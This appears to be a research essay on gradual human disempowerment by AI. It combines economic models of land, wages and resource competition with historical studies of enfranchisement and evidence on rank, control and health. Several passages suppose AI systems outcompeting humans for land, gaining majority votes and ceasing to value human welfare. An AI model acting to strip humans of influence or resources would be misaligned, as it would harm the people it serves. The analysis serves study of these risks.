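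Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond, with help from AI. This is a good reason not to panic about the early stages, but a weaker reason to wait, because the people with the most reason to act would already have lost their wages and much of their influence.

### Income, output and the price of land

Average human income falls only if the human share of output shrinks faster than output per human grows. In the running case it rises tenfold, but a tenfold income may still buy less if something people need becomes scarce. AI could make most goods cheaper, but it can't make much more land. Suppose a tenant's income rises tenfold, the price of land rises a thousandfold and all other prices stay the same. Suppose also that her preferences are of the type economists call Cobb–Douglas, which means that she always spends the same fraction of her income on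 each good. Let *a* be the fraction she spends on land, including the part of her food and housing costs that goes to landowners. Her cost of living then rises by a factor of 1,000^*a*, and her real income changes by a factor of

10 ÷ 1,000^*a*

If she spends a third of her income on land, her cost of living rises tenfold, so her real income is unchanged. Her real income rises by about 78% if she spends a quarter on land and falls by about 68% if she spends half.

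Even in the unchanged case, the tenant now uses a hundredth as much land as before and ten times as much of everything else. This is equally good under the formula, which assumes that more of other goods can always make up for less land. With food and shelter, that stops being true at some point. If the tenant spent her entire income on land, she could rent only 3% of what she used to. If she needs more than that to grow her food and have somewhere to sleep, she can't survive, however cheap everything else is. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) similarly argues that if growth is mostly virtual while food stays scarce, people with a tiny relative income may gain nothing from the growth or even die, and compares this to the role of biofuels in recent famines. Technology could help, for instance by growing food on much less land.

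The result is very different for someone who owns land. Suppose a woman had an income of 30, with 10 from the rental value of her land and 20 from other sources. After the change, her land has a rental value of 10,000 and her other income is 200. Her total income has risen 340-fold and her cost of living tenfold, so her real income has risen 34-fold. She could keep all her land and buy ten times as much of everything else, or rent out about two-thirds of the land and buy 340 times as much of everything else.

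How people fare in this example depends almost entirely on whether they own land. Owning a home is not enough, because most of a typical home's value comes from the building or from being close to other people. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They also doubt that land will become scarce soon. Owners of natural resources currently receive about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect this share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, which may take a long time. If humans owned all natural resources and nothing else, they would receive about 5% of income at first and nearly all of it in the end.

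Humans would have to keep their resources long enough to benefit from rising prices. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* gives the example of monkeys who own index funds and live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Buyers keep raising their bids for the forest, the government taxes it, and the monkeys eventually have to sell. Then they go broke paying rent. Similarly, a human who sold her land after its price had risen tenfold would miss most of a thousandfold rise, and would have to pay the higher price to buy it back.

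### Machines that compete for scarce resources

Land has been the main scarce resource before. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how, before industrialisation, population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive. Land was then worth far more relative to labour than it is today. Industrialisation made labour the scarce resource and wages rose, but AI could make labour abundant again.

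Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models what might happen next. Humans and machines both supply labour, and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. They compete for something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the simplest version their labour is interchangeable:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the fixed resource. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each human and each machine does. If markets are competitive, α is the fraction of output that goes to whoever owns the fixed resource.

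Machines multiply for as long as an extra machine produces more than it costs to maintain. When they stop, each machine earns exactly its upkeep, s_m. Since a human is paid at the same rate for the same work,

human wage = s_m × A_h ÷ A_m

A human who does a hundredth of a machine's work earns a hundredth of a machine's upkeep. If machines keep becoming more productive and their upkeep stays the same, the human wage falls towards zero. The owners of the fixed resource receive α × Y, so their income keeps growing with output. If those owners are human, humans become rich even though their wages would be too low to live on. Korinek says one could describe the machines in this case either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". This resembles Davidson's prediction that AI systems would earn only enough to run themselves.

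If the machines own the fixed resource, the economy can thrive without human customers, since machines buy what they need from one another. In the general version of the model, machine productivity keeps growing, and human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the property, and AI systems have none.
- AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods.
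- AI systems need something that only human labour can make.

Gradual disempowerment removes the third condition. Trade may not replace it, though some people hope it would because rich countries still trade with poor ones that are worse at making everything. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says the theory of comparative advantage predicts that both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side gains enough to live on. Barnett seems to agree about wages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his prediction that ordinary people may no longer earn enough to take part in a very fast-growing economy. His optimism therefore depends on property and government payments.

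The first condition conflicts with a proposal by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who want to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that an AI system without these rights has little to lose from a conflict with humans, while one with them can gain more from repeated trade. In Korinek's model, these rights make AI systems competitors for land. But they also give AI systems a stake in the property law that protects human land. A government might try to prevent the competition and keep the stake by letting AI systems own companies and money but not land, though companies with enough money might evade the ban or get it repealed.

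The economist Robin Hanson thinks a shared legal system could protect humans for some time. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy run by ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. Because copying an em is cheap, wages fall to about the cost of running one, which is far too little for a human to live on. Humans retire and live on investments. They start out owning most of the capital, so their wealth grows rapidly with the economy. But humans with no assets and nobody to support them may starve. Hanson expects ems to hesitate to seize human wealth as long as they rely on the same legal and financial systems to protect their own.

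### Dividing resources with digital minds

Humans might need only a tiny share of the world's resources if the total were large enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being out of them: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, the third could be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

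*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper doesn't explain where its 90% figure comes from. The figure presumably rests on the idea that extra wealth matters little to people who are already very rich, but it depends heavily on how little. Suppose the human population stays the same and well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as in the earlier function. A share of 0.01% then gives humans 90% of the possible gain only if output grows about 10^40-fold. If well-being is 1 − 1/income instead, a hundred-thousandfold increase is enough. *Questions about and Objections* also points out that Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that new technology might give humans expensive new ways to live extremely well, in which case they would lose more by having a small share.

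A small share could be plenty, since even 0.01% would leave the average human richer than before if output grew more than ten-thousandfold. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is maintaining an agreement to give humans that share. Digital minds could multiply very quickly, and if they had the same right to a basic income as humans, they could exhaust the budget. With 99 digital minds for every human, each payment would be a hundredth of what it would be if only humans qualified. That might be enough for a digital mind to live well, but not for a human. If digital minds also had equal votes, they would control the payments and the property laws.

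To avoid this, a government would have to favour humans or limit copying. Favouring humans over beings with equal moral status looks uncomfortably like racial discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom find limits on copying easier to defend, because people would probably accept similar limits on humans who could multiply as easily. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments might require parents to show they could support their children. The law might also require copies to share one vote.

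### Provision without bargaining power

Even if nobody needed humans' work or consent, and humans could not effectively resist, they could still live well with a claim on income that kept up with the price of what they need. A fixed sum of money would fail if land became a thousand times more expensive. A share of total output would do better, and owning land would protect them most directly against rising land prices. A ban on selling their land would stop people from ending up like the monkeys, but it would also prevent them from trading some of it for other goods. These claims would have to reach everyone, including people born later.

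Someone would also have to enforce the claims. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep real power even if they weren't needed for production, because many of them might still be able to cause serious destruction. But that ability is another kind of bargaining power, and a dangerous one. Without it, enforcement would depend on the goals of AI systems or of the few humans who control them.

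AIs might want the law to protect human property because this would help protect their own, as Hanson expects. This motive is strongest if a court that took human property would also make AI property less secure, and weak if everyone can see that courts would take property only from humans. Many past legal systems protected property reliably for some groups while taking it from others.

AIs might also care about humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. The motive would have to survive every redesign, since a generation that cared slightly less might build successors that cared even less.

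Even weak concern for humans might be enough to keep them well supplied while supporting them takes few resources. Duvenaud told Wiblin that goods and services could become much cheaper for a long period, during which nobody would have much reason to take anything from humans. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. If he is right, good treatment in the first few decades would be poor evidence of how humans will be treated later, because an acre that costs almost nothing to set aside today could then support millions of digital minds.

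Shulman and Bostrom compare humans with less influence than AI to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most of these groups have relatives, votes or friends in government. White rhinos have none of these. Conservationists saved the southern subspecies, but poachers killed almost all of the northern one.

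## What happened to groups that gained or lost the vote

A vote gives people some influence over a government that may not otherwise need them. If that influence matters, people who lose the vote should get less from the state, and people who gain it should get more. Comparing voters with non-voters is a poor test, because groups without the vote are often poorer and sicker for other reasons. Poor health can also reduce the number of votes a group can cast. *Court-mandated redistricting and disparities in infant mortality and deaths of despair* cites an estimate by Rodriguez that excess deaths among Black Americans reduced the voting-age population of 2004 by 1.7 million. Economists have therefore looked for changes in voting rules that affected some places but not similar places nearby.

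### Losing and regaining the vote in the American South

After the Civil War, federal troops protected Black men's right to vote in the South, and in 1876 about three-quarters of those eligible in Louisiana and South Carolina voted. The troops then withdrew. By 1910, eleven Southern states had passed laws, such as poll taxes and literacy tests, to keep Black citizens from voting. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) measures the effects of these laws by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties had similar farms and local attitudes, but their states passed the laws at different times.

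The laws reduced turnout by 8–22%, depending on the type of election. Teachers per child fell by 10–23% in Black schools, with no significant change in white schools. As a check, Naidu repeated the analysis with neighbouring counties in the same state, where the law was the same, and found no differences.

Naidu also estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income. The calculation measures harm by migration. For example, if a 1% fall in income normally drives out 0.2% of a county's workers and a voting law drives out 4%, the law was as bad for them as a 20% fall in income. Landowners gained, but much less than Black people lost. Farmland became about 3.5% more valuable per acre, although about 4% of the Black population left and farm output barely changed. On Naidu's figures, which come with many caveats, landowners received about 38 million dollars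 of extra income over a decade, while Black people in the border counties lost at least 19 million dollars a year.

The income estimate is the least secure result, because it depends on the border comparison. Some people who left a county may have just crossed the border, which would exaggerate the difference between the two sides. Naidu found similar effects using comparison counties further from the border. Across all Southern counties, however, land values rose only about half as much, an increase that could be due to chance, and the Black share of the population did not fall. The schooling result holds in the larger sample, but it weakens once the analysis accounts for the secret ballot, which states adopted in the same period.

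*Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) finds that after the Civil War, Black people made greater social and economic advances where the federal government enforced their rights more strictly. It suggests that Black political power led to higher property taxes, which paid for Black schools. Troops and federal officials also protected people in other ways, so the vote may not explain all of these gains.

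The Voting Rights Act of 1965 provides cleaner evidence, because it abolished literacy tests in the seven Southern states that still had them. Over four years, Black voter registration rose from about 34% to 57% in these states and from 60% to 71% in the other four Southern states. Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, ask whether state governments then sent more money to counties with many Black residents. They compare how state funding changed after the Act in these counties and in whiter ones, in states with and without the tests. This should remove the effect of anything that changed throughout the South, such as the decline of segregation.

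For every ten percentage points of Black population, a county in a literacy-test state received about 5% more state money per person than it otherwise would have. The average county received 12.4% more over the next decade and a half. Most of this money was for schools. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives a figure of 16.4%, rather than 12.4%, from the same research.

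Black voters achieved this without a majority. The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black state legislators, so the officials who redirected the money were nearly all white. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but he was courting Black voters in the 1970s.

Cascio and Washington acknowledge that county figures cannot show whether the money reached Black residents. A county could have spent it on white schools. A later draft reports that the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same areas, which makes that less likely. The study also measures how states divided their spending, not the total, so some counties may have gained at the expense of others.

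### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American women gained the vote state by state. Twenty-nine of the 48 states had given them at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to all women in 1920. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006) examines whether child deaths in each state departed from their earlier trend when women there gained the vote. The published version, *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, reports that child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

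The proposed explanation is that politicians spent more on public health to win women's votes. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands. Deaths from meningitis fell by 23% and deaths from diphtheria by 24%, which fits this explanation because cleaner homes help prevent both diseases. Politicians also acted before they knew how women would vote. Congress funded a national programme for mothers and infants in 1921, and one historian whom Miller quotes attributes this mainly to fear of punishment at the polls.

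A state might have given women the vote because they were already becoming more influential, so the law may have reflected their growing influence rather than caused it. But Miller finds no unusual fall in deaths just before the laws passed, and no difference between states that chose women's suffrage and those that had to accept it in 1920. A bigger problem is that the study has no data from before suffrage for many states, because only ten had adequate death records in 1900 and the last joined the national system in 1933.

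The laws had no measurable effect on babies under one or on adults, including the women who had gained the vote. Women presumably benefited when their children survived, but the study shows that politicians gave new voters something they wanted, not that the voters' own health improved. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues later found that when the first antibiotics arrived in 1937, deaths in childbirth fell further in states where women had gained the vote before 1920. Since all American women had the legal right to vote by 1937, this may reflect women's longer political experience in those states, or some older difference between the states.

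Most of the improvement in child survival had causes other than women's suffrage. Between 1900 and 1930, death rates fell by 72% for children aged one to four and by 59% for those aged five to nine. Miller attributes nearly a tenth of the overall decline to suffrage. A group whose political position never changed could therefore still have had most of the gains in child survival if it shared in the new knowledge and rising incomes.

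### Brazil's electronic ballots

In Brazil, replacing paper ballots with voting machines had much the same effect as giving more people the vote. Until the 1990s, Brazilians had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded many ballots as blank or invalid. The new machines had a telephone-style keypad, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about mistakes.

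In 1998 there were not enough voting machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compares municipalities just above and just below this cutoff, which should otherwise have been alike. The share of votes discarded was more than 10 percentage points lower just above the cutoff, and the difference was larger where more people were illiterate.

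Health care is largely the responsibility of state governments and municipalities, so Fujiwara then compares states. Suppose 80% of voters in one state and 30% in another lived in large municipalities, which switched to machines in 1998. The other voters, 20% in the first state and 70% in the second, switched in 2002. If the machines raised health care spending, the first state should have pulled ahead after 1998 and the second should have caught up after 2002.

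State health spending followed this pattern. A complete switch to machines raised health care's share of the state budget by 3.4 percentage points, from an average of about 10%. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points from 36%, and the share of babies with low birthweight fell by half a point from 7.7%. Neither changed significantly among more educated mothers. Total state spending did not clearly rise, so the money came mostly from a budget category called "administration and planning". Fujiwara notes that this could conceal cuts to programmes that helped other people.

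With only 27 states, the estimates are less certain than the design suggests. In the main analysis, the result for prenatal visits is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The machines also affected fraud, as well as who could vote successfully. According to *Free or fair elections?*, they prevented officials from adding votes during the count but made it more attractive for people to vote more than once. Politicians may therefore have responded partly to a change in fraud. This rival explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for why only less educated mothers benefited.

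### A larger share or a minimum

In most of these cases, people moved between having almost no usable vote and having one, so the studies are better evidence about the effects of having some minimum influence than about the effects of having more or less influence than others. Brazil is a mixed case. Voting machines gave a vote that counted to people whose ballots officials used to discard, but less educated Brazilians as a group already had many valid votes, and the machines increased their share.

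Studies of who holds office come closer to testing the effect of relative influence alone. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* covers Brazil from 2000 to 2015, when women could already vote. Electing a female mayor was associated with a fall of 0.027 percentage points in the death rate of children under five. The associated fall was 0.038 points when women held at least 20% of state legislative seats. These associations are small, and places that elect women may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

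When American women gained the vote, men kept theirs but had a smaller share of the total. Miller's draft cites an estimate that the proportion of adults who voted immediately rose by half. If men kept voting as before, their share of all votes fell from 100% to about 67%. Yet adult mortality did not measurably change, and boys' survival improved about as much as girls'. Mortality is a crude measure of welfare, but these results show no sign that men suffered from losing a third of their relative influence. One likely reason is that men and women lived in the same households and wanted the same children to survive.

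The Voting Rights Act also shows that a minority can do well if politicians have to compete for its votes. In principle, this could apply even to a very small minority. If humans had 1% of the votes and two AI-led parties had 49.5% each, either party could win by attracting the humans. If all the AI voters supported one party, the humans' 1% could not change the result, as in the vote on the dam. Humans' prospects would depend less on the size of their share than on whether AI systems disagreed with one another.

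### Rulers nobody could vote out

All four studies concern politicians who faced elections, so they cannot show how people fare without elections. Comparisons between countries are inconclusive. Fujiwara cites Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, who argued in 2004 that autocracies and democracies do not differ in their policies. Fujiwara also cites a survey by Acemoglu and colleagues, who called the evidence on democracy and redistribution "both voluminous and full of contradictory results". These inconclusive comparisons are compatible with the four studies, because dictators may provide schools and clinics out of fear of revolt or a desire for healthy workers, even if elected politicians provide them to win votes.

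People have sometimes done very well under rulers they could not remove. Britain appointed Hong Kong's governors until 1997, and by then people in Hong Kong lived longer on average than people in Britain. People in mainland China could not vote out their rulers either, and a famine killed tens of millions of them around 1960. Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies because governments that face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent them. If he is right, the vote may do more to prevent disasters than to improve life in ordinary years, and a study of average outcomes could easily miss this.

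Qatar is a difficult case for the theory that states serve the people they need. Its citizens cannot vote out the emir, and the state gets most of its revenue from gas and oil, but it gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs. Migrant workers, who make up most of the population and do most of the work, fare much worse. The ruling family shares a nationality, a religion and often ancestors with the citizens, and it may also fear their anger. Humans under AI rule might also be unnecessary to the economy, but they would have no family ties to their rulers.

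### From human rulers to AI systems

A well-meaning AI group might not need elections to learn what people want, since it could ask them. Votes carry information, but the evidence suggests that they mainly affected politicians' incentives. Alabama's government could tell without an election that Black schools were short of money, but after 1965 politicians could lose votes by neglecting them. An AI group that already cared about humans would not need this incentive, and the studies provide little evidence about such a ruler because few of the politicians in them fit that description.

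Southern landowners had a reason to take from Black citizens, because taxes on land paid for schools. An AI group would have a similar reason if it wanted the land or energy that humans used, though only a weak one while these were plentiful. However, Naidu's figures show that rulers may impose a large loss on others for a much smaller gain if they do not bear the loss themselves, so even a small gain could put humans at risk.

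The groups in these studies also remained useful as workers. Southern landowners lost labour when Black families left, which somewhat limited how badly they could treat them. Humans whose work nobody needed could not protect themselves by threatening to leave. But landowners also oppressed Black people partly because they needed their labour. After the troops left, Southern states passed labour and tenancy laws that favoured landowners over workers, and *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* finds that Black advances were weaker in the cotton-plantation zones. AI systems that had no use for human labour would have no reason to force people to work.

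Human rulers and the people they rule also catch the same diseases. A rich family in 1910 had a selfish reason to support hygiene in poor districts, because diphtheria could spread to its own children. AI systems would not catch diphtheria, so they would need some other reason to value human health.

The largest difference is economic growth. Southern farm output hardly changed when Black citizens lost the vote, so a smaller share meant fewer goods. In the running case, output grows a thousandfold while humans' share of influence falls to 1%. Naidu's estimates imply that each 1% fall in turnout came with a fall of between 1% and 2% in Black workers' income. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same relation held between human influence and human income at every scale:

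income = output × influence^e

Here each quantity is a multiple of its old level, and e is the percentage fall in income that comes with a 1% fall in influence. If e is 1, human income rises tenfold, as in the running case. If e is 1.5, in the middle of Naidu's range, income stays the same. If e is 2, income falls to a tenth of its old level. Even if influence and income were related in this way, the historical estimates would be too imprecise to show whether humans ended up richer or poorer. They also come from laws that cut turnout by less than a quarter, and the relation could be very different when a group loses 99% of its influence.

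## How low rank and lack of control affect mood and health

People can have plenty of money and still be anxious, humiliated or ill. Pettit (1997) argued in *Republicanism* that domination tends to harm people in these ways even if the dominating agent never interferes. They can't tell when the agent might act against them, so they have to keep it happy by watching its moods, flattering it and staying out of its way. They also come to feel inferior, because everyone knows they are at its mercy.

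Pettit uses these burdens to explain why freedom is valuable, but his claim that subordination causes them could be false. According to *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a long tradition holds that people in servitude live in permanent uncertainty even if nobody interferes with them. But a servant whose master has been gentle for forty years may worry less than a free labourer who could lose his job any week. Flattery doesn't always come from a sense of inferiority either, since a courtier may flatter a king he despises.

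Most relevant research measures rank or personal control rather than domination itself. Rank and control usually go together, because people at the bottom of an organisation also get to decide less. Which of them causes the harm matters for life under an AI group, because the group could outrank humans and still leave them in charge of their own work and homes. It could therefore avoid harm from lack of personal control more easily than harm from low rank.

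### Rank among civil servants

The best-known evidence on rank and human health comes from the British civil service. Brunner (2007), in *Biology and Health Inequality*, describes the first Whitehall study, which examined 17,530 London civil servants, all middle-aged men in stable jobs. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade, such as messengers and doorkeepers, died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Death rates rose with each step down the hierarchy. Severe poverty can't explain this pattern, because even professionals on good salaries died at higher rates than the administrators above them. Men in lower grades also smoked more and exercised less, but *Social gradients in child and adolescent antisocial behavior* notes that such risk factors account for only part of the difference.

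A second study, Whitehall II, has followed 10,308 men and women since 1985. In 1997, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that the odds of new heart disease were 1.5 times as high in the lowest grades as in the highest for men, and 1.47 times as high for women. Job control, meaning how much say people have over how and when they do their work, explained more of this gap than any other factor they examined. Adjusting for job control, height and the standard risk factors together almost eliminated the gap, reducing the ratios to 0.95 for men and 1.07 for women. In the same year, Hans Bosma and colleagues found that differences in grade did not explain the link between low job control and heart disease. The link also appeared when someone other than the worker assessed how much control a job allowed, so it does not arise only because people who already felt unwell rated their control as lower.

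This evidence suggests that lack of control contributed more to illness among low-ranking civil servants than low rank itself, but the two are hard to separate with this kind of data. *Social inequalities in multimorbidity, frailty, disability, and transitions to mortality* points out that civil service grade also reflects education and income. *Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study* found that, among 528 participants, people from lower grades had less job control, but also more money worries, fewer social contacts, more hostility and less optimism. Adjusting for job control may therefore also adjust for some of the effects of loneliness or money worries.

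Poor health can also keep people in low grades, for example when someone misses a promotion because they are often off sick. Anne Case and Christina Paxson reanalysed the Whitehall II data in 2011 and found that people's health in childhood predicted the grade at which they entered the civil service and how far they rose. They also found that health predicted later grade, but grade did not predict later health once they allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Michael Anderson and Marmot reached a different conclusion in 2012. They compared parts of the civil service where promotions were common with parts where they were rare. A worker's health has little effect on how many posts fall vacant, so this comparison largely excludes the effect of health on promotion. They estimated that a promotion reduced the risk of heart disease over fifteen years by roughly 3 to 13 percentage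 points. This is good evidence that promotion improves health, but promotion brings higher pay and more control as well as higher rank.

### Monkeys with assigned ranks

Researchers can't randomly assign people to high- or low-ranking jobs, but they can assign rank to monkeys. Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2016) placed 45 female rhesus macaques in nine new groups of five, introducing them one at a time. Females introduced earlier usually ranked higher. After a year, the researchers regrouped the females with others that had held the same or neighbouring ranks. In Scientific American's *Who's Top Monkey?*, Jenny Tung, who helped lead the study, compared this to forming a group of only CEOs, some of whom would fall to the bottom. A female's rank in the first year did not predict her rank in the second, so the results can't be due to healthier animals always rising to the top.

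Rank changed how the monkeys' immune cells worked. In natural killer cells, which attack infected cells, the activity of 1,676 genes varied with rank. Rank had a smaller effect on helper T cells and no detectable effect on monocytes. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a compound from bacteria, those from low-ranking females had a stronger inflammatory response. These effects were largely reversible. For about 80% of the rank-sensitive genes in natural killer cells, rank affected activity in the same direction in both years, even though the monkeys had changed ranks.

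Rank in this study may have mattered partly because other monkeys harassed low-ranking females more and groomed them less. In natural killer cells, harassment helped explain the effect of rank for about 8% of the rank-sensitive genes, and lack of grooming did so for 33%. In helper T cells, the figures were about 17% and 18%. A lack of friendly contact may therefore do at least as much harm as bullying. If so, low rank might do much less damage when it brings neither isolation nor harassment.

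A later experiment measured something closer to health than gene activity. Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, gave a flu vaccine to 47 female macaques with assigned ranks. The top-ranked quarter had an antibody response about 1.5 times as strong as the bottom quarter's. A second test, of whether the antibodies blocked the virus, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The researchers then reshuffled the ranks and gave a booster a year later. The response to the booster depended on a monkey's rank at the first vaccination and not clearly on her current rank, so some effects of low rank can last after the rank changes.

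Other animal evidence is less consistent. *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* (2026) compared 27 female macaques that had kept their ranks since infancy and found no significant effect of rank on baseline levels of inflammation or the stress hormone cortisol. *The costs of dominance* reports that high-ranking male greenfinches clear a virus faster than low-ranking ones, but high-ranking Brandt's voles have lower antibody levels. The effect of rank on health seems to depend on what life at each rank is like.

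### Respect in small groups

Human happiness seems to depend more on rank in small groups than on rank in society. In *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that respect from friends, classmates and colleagues predicted happiness better than socioeconomic status did. One of their studies surveyed 80 members of student groups. Another followed business students through graduation and found that their happiness rose and fell with their standing among the people around them.

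Happier people may win more respect. To test this, the 2012 paper had people in an experiment compare themselves with someone at the top or the bottom of a status ladder. Those who compared themselves with someone at the bottom reported being happier. But a replication in many laboratories found a slight difference in the opposite direction, as Anderson and Hildreth (2024) acknowledge in *Status and subjective well-being*. They suggest that thinking about a high-status person may have made participants feel high-status themselves.

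Anderson and Hildreth therefore tried a more direct method. Students came to the laboratory in groups of five and rated one another's status, supposedly to choose a leader for a later exercise. The researchers then gave each student a false result that put the student's own status at either 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale, and the rest of the group's at either 4 or 6. Immediately afterwards, the students answered questions about their mood and satisfaction with life. The table gives average well-being on a combined scale where individual scores typically differed from the average by about 0.6. The first experiment had 226 participants. The second had 405, but the table excludes about half of them, who first wrote about their most important values.

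| Student's own status | Status of the others | Well-being, first experiment | Well-being, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

When everyone in a group received the same amount of respect, the amount made little difference to how happy they were. Students whose whole group had a 4 were about as happy as students whose whole group had a 6. Ranking below everyone else lowered well-being by about 0.4 in both experiments. Ranking above everyone else raised it in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. Writing about personal values did not protect the students who ranked lowest.

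The experiments show that low relative status can make people unhappy, but they covered only a few minutes and students at one university, so the effect may not last or apply to other people. Some of the students may also have guessed what the researchers expected, although only a few said they doubted the feedback. Tyler and Blader, whose work Anderson and Hildreth discuss, found that people's self-esteem depended on whether their group respected them and hardly at all on whether it respected others more.

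### Control in nursing homes

In the classic experiment on personal control, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and an evening to watch a film. On the other floor, he told residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. Nurses watered their plants, and the staff assigned them a film night. Three weeks later, 93% of the residents in the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% in the second. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, and 13 of the 44 in the second.

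These results are much less secure than their fame suggests. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so a kinder nurse or a stomach bug on one floor could have produced the difference. They later corrected an error in their calculation of the difference in deaths, and the corrected result could plausibly be due to chance. Even if the benefit was real, it may have come from the administrator's encouraging speech rather than any decision the residents made.

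Another nursing-home experiment from 1976 helps separate the effects of control from those of certainty. Richard Schulz divided about forty residents into four groups. Residents in the first group decided when students visited them and for how long. The second group had no say but knew the times in advance, the third received visits without warning, and the fourth received none. The residents who only knew the times did as well as those who chose them, and both groups did better than the other two. This suggests that people may benefit as much from predicting what will happen as from deciding it, which fits Pettit's claim about uncertainty.

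After the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up over the next few years. The residents who had been able to choose or predict their visits had declined and no longer did better than the others. With so few people this might be chance, but it could also mean that losing control is worse than never having had it.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tested how much money people will give up to decide for themselves. In an experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), one player could choose a project herself or let another player choose it. She stated the minimum effort the other player would have to put in for her to hand over the choice, which showed the point at which she was indifferent between the two options. The experimenters later offered her the payoffs from each option as lotteries, with no decision attached. On average, players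 valued the lottery from handing over the choice 16.7% more highly, so they had been giving up about that much to stay in control.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer. Based on their beliefs about their chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8–15% of expected earnings to keep control.

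A newer experiment, *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026), found a smaller average and large differences between people. The researchers first found two lotteries that a participant liked equally, so it made no financial difference who chose between them. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Across 1,422 people, the average was 5% of the lottery's expected value. About 54% would pay to choose, giving up 14% on average, while 27% would pay not to choose, giving up 9% on average. The remaining 19% didn't care. Some people would therefore welcome making fewer decisions, at least when the outcomes are equally good.

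These payments could reflect a liking for choice, a liking for power or a dislike of other people's interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tested these motives separately in an auction for the right to make a decision. Participants valued that right at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, beyond its financial benefit. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56–77% of them, and the study found only weak evidence that people enjoyed choosing or having power over others. But Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce interference when doing so brought them no other benefit.

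If interference is the problem, it should matter who or what takes over the decision. When Freundt and colleagues let a coin toss decide instead of a person, the average payment fell from 67 points to 33. Among participants who made highly consistent choices, the payment in the coin-toss case was too small to distinguish from zero. People seem to mind another person deciding for them more than losing the choice itself, although some may have seen tossing a coin as their own way of choosing.

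People may object to someone else deciding for them even when that person means well. Neri and Rommeswinkel report that in the experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz, people gave up more to keep control when the other player's interests were closer to their own. But none of these experiments shows that keeping a decision made people feel better. Freundt and colleagues found no relation between what people paid and how free or in control they felt in their lives.

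### Handing decisions to AI

People seem to mind an AI system's decisions less than another person's. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent or a person. Participants kept too many decisions even after learning that both the AI and the person performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In three experiments with 841 people, *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) likewise found little general reluctance to let algorithms decide. Participants weighed the loss of control against the chance of a better result in choices about money and romance.

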